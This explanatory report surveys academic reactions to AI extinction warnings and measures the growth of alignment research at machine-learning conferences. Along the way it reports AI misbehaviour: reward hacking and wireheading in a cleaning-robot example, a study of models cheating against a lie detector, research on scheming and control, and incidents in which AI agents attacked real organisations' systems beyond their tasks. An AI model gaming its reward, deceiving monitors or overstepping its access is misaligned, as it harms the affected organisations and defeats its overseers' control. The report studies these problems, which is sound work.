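A related complaint is that the warnings exclude other experts. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told *Nature* that letters by industry leaders are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert", an example of what Gieryn calls boundary work. Researchers who study AI's social effects feel that alignment researchers and their wealthy allies have shut them out of politics, much as alignment researchers feel that academics have shut them out of science. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, ethicists similarly accuse technology leaders and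 "spotlight-seeking luminaries" of monopolising the debate, and blame reporters for inviting them. A calmer letter from the same people would not meet this objection, but inviting other experts to help write it might.

Other critics think the people giving the warnings are sincere but object to their beliefs. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites several researchers who contest the motives and values behind claims about AGI, including Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres. Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI grew out of a group of related ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, whose roots they trace to eugenics. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) describes technology leaders as "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable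 and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

Newport's view is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings are marketing. The more he talked to sources connected to the AI companies, the more he came to believe that futurist ideas, not commercial pressure, drove much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. He wrote that they are "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably", and called for intervention. He rejects the forecast of extinction but shares some of the forecasters' goals. He also thinks the labs' recklessness could cause real damage, as it did when OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face in summer 2026.

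The general reply to attacks on motives is that they don't show whether the claim is true. Price observes that people who warn of new dangers usually annoy someone with interests at stake, and that good institutions ignore attacks on the character of those people unless the attacks bear on the credibility of their advice. Motives do affect credibility to some extent here, because most people cannot check a forecast about superintelligence and have to rely on the forecaster. But every side has interests. In *AI Risks* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe a debate between factions that rarely acknowledge one another's views, some concerned with business revenue and others with national security. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, the journalists Samrat X and Sharma (2026) sensibly conclude that executives' warnings may be self-serving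 and that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

### How academics received the 2025 book

Academic responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concentrate on its argument, although its title makes it an obvious target for objections to popular framing. William MacAskill, an Oxford-trained philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, called the book disappointing in a short online review. He thought it relied too heavily on an analogy between training AI and biological evolution, and assumed a sudden leap in AI progress. He takes existential risk from AI very seriously, so neither hostility to the movement nor unfamiliarity with the literature explains his verdict.

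In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis discusses the book together with "AI 2027". He identifies a chain of claims that both works inherit from earlier writers, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. He examines each claim in turn, as an academic would with any serious theory. But he also summarises both works as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares set no such date, and "AI 2027" has an ending in which humanity survives. The dramatic presentation may well have contributed to this mistake, which is similar to the one Etzioni's readers came away with about Bostrom nine years earlier.

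The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues against such forecasts in a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with the passage from "AI 2027" in which an AI system releases biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors. Pinker then reminds readers that 2027, which the forecasters had considered the most likely year, was about six weeks away. The scenario did not cause his scepticism, which goes back at least to a book he published in 2018. But its specific details and date made it easier for him to ridicule than a vaguer warning would have been, though they also made it easier to test.

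Some academics reacted more warmly. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called Yudkowsky and Soares's book the most important of the decade. He was a likely supporter, as president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The dramatic, popular book also introduced catastrophic AI risk to academics far from computer science, who might never have opened a technical paper on alignment. The physician Mark Huntington reviewed it for the journal *Family Medicine* in 2026, noting its use of storytelling, analogies and fables. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, called the title provocative and then set out the argument for students.

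Reviewers outside universities were more willing to discuss tone. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book "marginally less condescending" than its authors' earlier writing but significantly less coherent. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the argument a "daisy chain of thought experiments". Machine-learning researchers in Gates and Burns's study had made a similar complaint about philosophical approaches. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, begins with a post from April Fool's Day 2022 in which a co-founder of MIRI announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", so readers encounter the messenger's reputation before the argument.

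In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called the first two parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. He would recommend the book to lay readers, but he was not persuaded of its thesis because he thought it ignored crucial counterarguments. A book can evidently explain a worry well to the public and still fail to convince specialists, even those who share much of it.

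### Which objections a change of framing could remove

The published objections come down to eight complaints, and different changes would be needed to answer each of them.

| Objection | Target | Would milder wording help? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is too far away to matter | Content | A little, if readers wrongly think the warning predicts imminent doom |
| Nobody knows how to get there from current systems | Content | No, only technical evidence would |
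| Institutions can stop AI from gaining dangerous power | Content | No, this depends on how AI is used and controlled |
| The warnings distract from present harms | Framing | Partly, though critics also want money and attention for those harms |
| The warnings sound like science fiction | Framing | Yes, for many readers |
| Companies profit from the fear | Messenger | No, but independent messengers might |
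| Executives and technologists crowd out other experts | Messenger | No, but including those experts might |
| The movement behind the warnings is ideological | Messenger | Hardly at all |

Milder wording could remove most of one objection and parts of two others. The number of objections does not show how many academics hold each one, and the complaint about science fiction may be much more common in conversation than in print. Some objections, such as Dietterich's to the AI Impacts survey, are unrelated to dramatic wording.

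The objections can also reinforce each other. An academic who finds the argument weak has more reason to look for a hidden motive, and one who distrusts the companies may not read the argument closely. Milder wording might therefore help indirectly, by persuading sceptics to read far enough to learn what the claim is. Etzioni and El Louadi both criticised a prediction about timing that the authors had not made. Correcting that misunderstanding would have left them with other objections, but those would have addressed the actual argument.

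## How far alignment has entered computer science

AI safety has entered academic conferences despite academics' published objections. In 2019, nine of the 2,701 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, were about AI safety. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 safety papers, about one in twelve of all the papers they accepted. Conference places, prizes and jobs are scarce, so how institutions allocate them is better evidence of credibility than professors' essays. But most of the safety papers concern problems that sound nothing like human extinction, partly because of a 2016 paper.

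### From wireheading to reward hacking

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described the danger as one of accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent machines with the wrong goals, and they thought this could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They offered five research problems, illustrated by an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should not break things its designers forgot to mention, or cheat on its measure of success. It should learn from feedback that is impractical to give often, explore safely, and cope with places unlike the one it trained in.

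The problem of cheating, which Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking, is a good example of the translation. In its alarming form, which specialists called "wireheading", a very capable machine seizes control of its own reward signal because that is easier than doing what people want, and harms anyone who might interfere. They treated this as an extreme case of an ordinary fault, in which a designer writes a formal objective and the system finds a solution that scores well but defeats the designer's purpose.

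Suppose the cleaning robot loses one point each minute for every mess visible to its camera. It starts with ten messes and can clear one a minute. It loses 9 + 8 + … + 0 = 45 points if it cleans them all up, but none if it covers the camera. An algorithm that maximises points will favour covering the camera, even without malice or superintelligence.

Researchers can run experiments on the problem in this form. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving ordinary learning agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its own perceptions, and testing which training methods keep it working on the real task. They also proposed capping the reward, combining several measures of success, and planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that reveal when a system is cheating. They cited real cases, such as an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead acted as a radio that picked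 up signals from a nearby computer.

Amodei and colleagues kept some of the original worry. They warned that a system might coerce or harm a person who controls its reward, and that a sufficiently capable one might recognize the trip wires meant to catch it. But a reader could accept that all five problems are real without believing that AI might kill everyone. They had changed the claim as well as the tone, so the success of their approach doesn't show that academics will accept the extinction thesis if someone states it in the same tone.

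The technical version had critics too. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the five problems to real cases and argued that such frameworks do not adequately address some of the difficulties that arise in practice.

### What the word "alignment" now covers

Research activity rose at about the same time. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase from 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh) found steady growth from 2016. Machine learning as a whole was also growing quickly in those years, so neither finding shows that *Concrete Problems* caused the increase.

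The vocabulary then spread well beyond the people who had introduced it. By 2025 researchers were publishing more than 200 papers a year on "preference alignment", according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026). Preference alignment means training language models to give the answers people prefer, and companies that sell chatbots need this work whether or not anyone there fears a catastrophe.

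The alignment track at AAAI's 2025 conference shows how much the word now covers. AAAI (2025) lists 66 papers. Stuart Russell co-wrote one about whether an AI system will let people switch it off, which is close to the original worry. Another is about electromagnetic attacks on self-driving cars, and a third evaluates classroom questions that teachers wrote with AI's help. No title mentions extinction or superintelligence. The 2026 track had at least 97 papers, including one on how to measure the realism of three-dimensional shapes (AAAI, 2026).

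Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this breadth as a strength. They reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group covered errors caused by noisy or unusual data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included papers on systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and a few on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the long tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, and that existential risk should not define it. But their search terms were variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so they were bound to find a lot of work on robustness to noise. They also left out LessWrong and most work that was not peer reviewed, where much of the research on catastrophic risk appears. Their review is good evidence that safety research is broad, but weaker evidence of how much of it concerns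 catastrophe.

### The growth in papers

The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* has the yearly count that covers the most years. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at the three conferences. The count includes work on the most capable AI systems and on misalignment, and puts fairness and general reliability in other categories.

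| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Prominent popular warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 | – |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 | – |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 | – |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 | Pause letter (March), extinction statement (May) |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 | – |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 | "AI 2027" (April), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September) |
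| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 | – |

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found nearly the same pattern in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language and some on ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The agreement between the two counts is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because both used similar definitions and language models from the same developer. But Silva also ran a sample through another company's model, which agreed on 98% of the decisions about which papers to keep as candidates.

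The rise disappears under a much broader definition of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, includes topics such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, also put the share at 2% for 2017 to 2022. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* acknowledges that there is no authoritative definition, so none can settle which count is right. The narrow counts are closer to alignment and also cover the years since 2023.

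Some of the growth in the narrow counts is probably relabelling, as it was with "nano". Under these definitions, a researcher who tricked image classifiers in 2019 was working on reliability, but would now be working on safety if they tricked chatbots into giving dangerous instructions. Researchers also had few highly capable systems to study before 2022.

A rising share could mean that people submitted more safety papers or that reviewers became more favorable to them. The conferences accepted 20 to 30% of all submissions throughout, but neither count includes a separate acceptance rate for safety papers. Either way, reviewers from across machine learning were willing to accept hundreds of safety papers a year.

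### Prizes, tracks and posts

ICLR (2025) gave one of its three Outstanding Paper awards to alignment research on making safety training affect more than the first few words of a model's answer. NeurIPS (2025) did not list alignment among the themes of its seven best papers and runners-up. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) lists two winners, neither on alignment judging by their titles. ICML's two winners in 2026 were about a method for generating text and images. One alignment paper out of fourteen is roughly what one would expect from safety's share of all papers, but the sample is too small to detect a modest bias against alignment work.

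*Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) lists an honourable mention for a study of what happens when developers train a language model against a lie detector while it writes code and has chances to cheat. The study follows directly from the cleaning robot example. The judges remarked that the language of deception and honesty "can appear somewhat anthropomorphic", but praised the paper for tackling an important problem. Their objection was mild, however, and the paper was technical. They also judged it without seeing the authors' names, so the award can show that alignment research is respectable, but not whether academics respect the people who warn about extinction.

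Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won the prize for best position paper at the same conference with a paper arguing that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. Fringe fields seldom attract this kind of criticism, which depends on alignment techniques working well enough for governments to want them.

AAAI held its special track on alignment in both 2025 and 2026. In its call for papers for 2026, AAAI (2025) said it wanted to put alignment problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research" and listed superintelligence among the topics. This is a striking change from 2016, when Etzioni cited the society's fellows as evidence that superintelligence was too distant to worry about. But a separate track can also keep a subject apart from the rest of the field. Authors had to choose between the alignment track and the main track, and AAAI judged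 submissions to the alignment track partly by their relevance to alignment.

Hiring would be a stronger test than publication, because a department that appoints an alignment researcher commits itself for decades and knows whom it is getting. There seems to be no yearly count of alignment professorships, courses or public grants to compare with the paper counts, only scattered examples such as Russell's centre at Berkeley. Two of the three organisers of AAAI's 2026 track work at MIT and the other at Colorado State University. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, is now a machine-learning professor. These examples show that some departments will hire people who work on alignment, but not how many good candidates others have turned away.

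### University work and company work

Universities produce most of the research under ETO's broad definition. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists eight universities or public institutes and two companies among the ten most prolific organisations. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles. Company research is cited more per article, with the most prolific company averaging about 200 citations and Carnegie Mellon about 90.

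The narrower count in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* includes 107 safety papers involving Google DeepMind, 74 involving OpenAI and 51 involving Anthropic. Together, the three companies were involved in at most about a tenth of the 2,300 papers with retrievable text. Companies often join work that other people lead, and Google DeepMind led only 42 papers by this count. The MATS fellowship led 48, and Bengio's institute, Mila, led 46, although the criteria for attributing papers to Mila were looser than those for companies. Counting conference papers also understates companies' safety research, because they publish much of it in their own reports and blog posts.

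Most of the growth in safety papers has come from researchers whom the dedicated AI safety community neither employs nor visibly funds. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the authors' list. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The authors estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the result much. This growth suggests that alignment is no longer a clique that academics avoid, though some of these researchers may have little interest in catastrophic risk and may not think of themselves as part of AI safety.

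### Safety and ethics researchers

Safety researchers have gained acceptance in machine learning, but they still mostly work apart from those who study bias, privacy and discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. They found that 83% of co-author links were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

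Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection between the camps as fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 86% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so nearly all of the concentration comes from the way scientists collaborate in general. The divide is real, but half of those with at least two papers in the collection had published on both subjects or on mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller did not compare the divide with the gap between other neighbouring specialisms, such as vision and language, so it is hard to know how much of it comes from hostility and how much from different methods.

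Silva's count also shows that ethics research didn't shrink, at least at these conferences, despite the complaint that safety crowds it out. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213, but ethics papers had nearly quadrupled since 2020, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Silva objects to what safety researchers leave out. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, and none names Black communities.

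### Growth after the warnings of 2023

The growth in alignment papers accelerated after the spring of 2023, whereas it should have slowed if dramatic warnings had damaged the field's standing. Researchers submit papers months before a conference, so 2024 is the first year in which most of the accepted papers came after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose by 0.6 percentage points in 2023, by 2.6 points in 2024, and by about two points in each year since.

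The share grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 1.4 in 2026. This proportional slowdown is normal for a field that starts from almost nothing, and there is little reason to blame "AI 2027" for it. It is too early to judge the effect of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because researchers submitted most of the 2026 papers within about five months of its publication.

The record rules out a backlash large enough to stop the field from growing, but not a smaller one, because the share might have reached 10% by 2026 without the warnings. It also wouldn't show whether the warnings put off academics who would never have written a safety paper anyway, which matters if those academics sit on hiring committees.

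Ethics research provides a rough comparison. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave researchers in both fields more to study, but only safety's share rose, so something must have favoured safety in particular. One possible cause is the warnings of 2023, which were about safety and not bias. Another is that chatbots created technical problems, such as how to find and block harmful requests, which these counts include under safety.

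### Other reasons for the growth

The kind of work that grew fits the second explanation better. Silva found that safety research shifted from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. All three became far more useful once millions of people were using language models. Researchers could also test ideas about misbehaviour on systems capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying.

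Funding also contributed to the growth, although its source is hard to trace. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder. But those are about 5% of all the safety papers, so its direct grants cannot account for most of the growth. Its indirect influence is probably larger, because it has also paid for training and for organisations whose former members now work elsewhere. The influence of company money is even harder to measure, because a student who hopes for a job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind has a good reason to write a safety paper even if neither company pays for it.

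Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also spoke out about AI risk in the spring of 2023, just before the sharpest rise. Silva quotes an interview from that year in which Hinton called the prospect of machines replacing people as the "apex intelligence" a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. A doctoral student who wanted to work on alignment could now tell a sceptical supervisor that two of the field's most distinguished figures thought it important. Their support probably mattered, but nobody has measured its effect, which is impossible to separate from that of the popular warnings because both men signed the extinction statement. Their reputations may have made up for any harm the alarming message did.

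The *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, too late to have started the rise, but it may have helped sustain it. Bengio led the work, and the contributors include Hinton and Russell but also Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Thomas Dietterich, who had declined the AI Impacts survey. Meta was among the reviewers, though none of its leaders signed the extinction statement. People who disagree strongly about extinction were evidently willing to work together on a sober assessment of AI's risks, although contributing to a large report doesn't imply agreement with everything in it. Roytburg and Miller complain that the report largely neglects bias and fairness.

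Misbehaviour in real systems may be more persuasive than any endorsement. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

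These incidents cannot explain the growth so far, because researchers had already written the papers in the 2026 counts. They are useful evidence about the danger, though, and closely match what Amodei and colleagues meant by an accident, in which a system does harm while carrying out a task people set it. Computer scientists who dislike thought experiments can study the logs. But the incidents do not settle the argument about extinction. A sceptic can reasonably describe them as a security failure that better engineering would have prevented, while someone who fears superintelligence can point out that a more capable system would do more damage after the same mistake. Papers at the 2027 conferences will give a first indication of whether the incidents changed what academics study.

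### Whether the extinction thesis came in as well

Very little of this research is openly about catastrophe. Silva counted 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety total, on four topics closely tied to it: biological risk, deceptive scheming by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, and keeping control of systems that may be working against their developers. The same four topics account for 101 of the 2,328 papers (4.3%) in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which includes papers from 2026. In Silva's collection, 37% of safety abstracts mention no harm.

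These figures understate the work that bears on catastrophic risk. Each paper could have only one main topic, and neither total includes scalable oversight, which researchers developed partly for systems too capable for people to check. Adding scalable oversight and the theory of rational agents to the four topics in the larger count gives 292 papers, or about an eighth. Interpretability research might also help people detect a dangerous system, even if the abstract doesn't mention that use. A researcher who worries about extinction may not mention it in a paper because reviewers dislike the subject, or because it adds nothing to an explanation of how a neural network works internally.

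The absence of extinction from conference papers is also weak evidence that academics reject the idea. Machine-learning conferences publish experiments and proofs, and no experiment can yet test a forecast of extinction, so researchers could believe it and still not write papers about it. The surveys of AI researchers show that many academics don't dismiss it. The record strongly supports the view that technical alignment work has become respectable, but it shows only that the extinction thesis has not become a normal subject for a research paper.

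Machine-learning researchers have taken up the word "alignment" and mostly applied it to the faults of current products, much as scientists borrowed Drexler's word "nanotechnology" for their own work. But the original concern, how to control superintelligence, has fared better than Drexler's original idea did. AAAI invites papers on it, and about an eighth of the safety papers at the main conferences address problems that the people who first raised it would recognise as their own.
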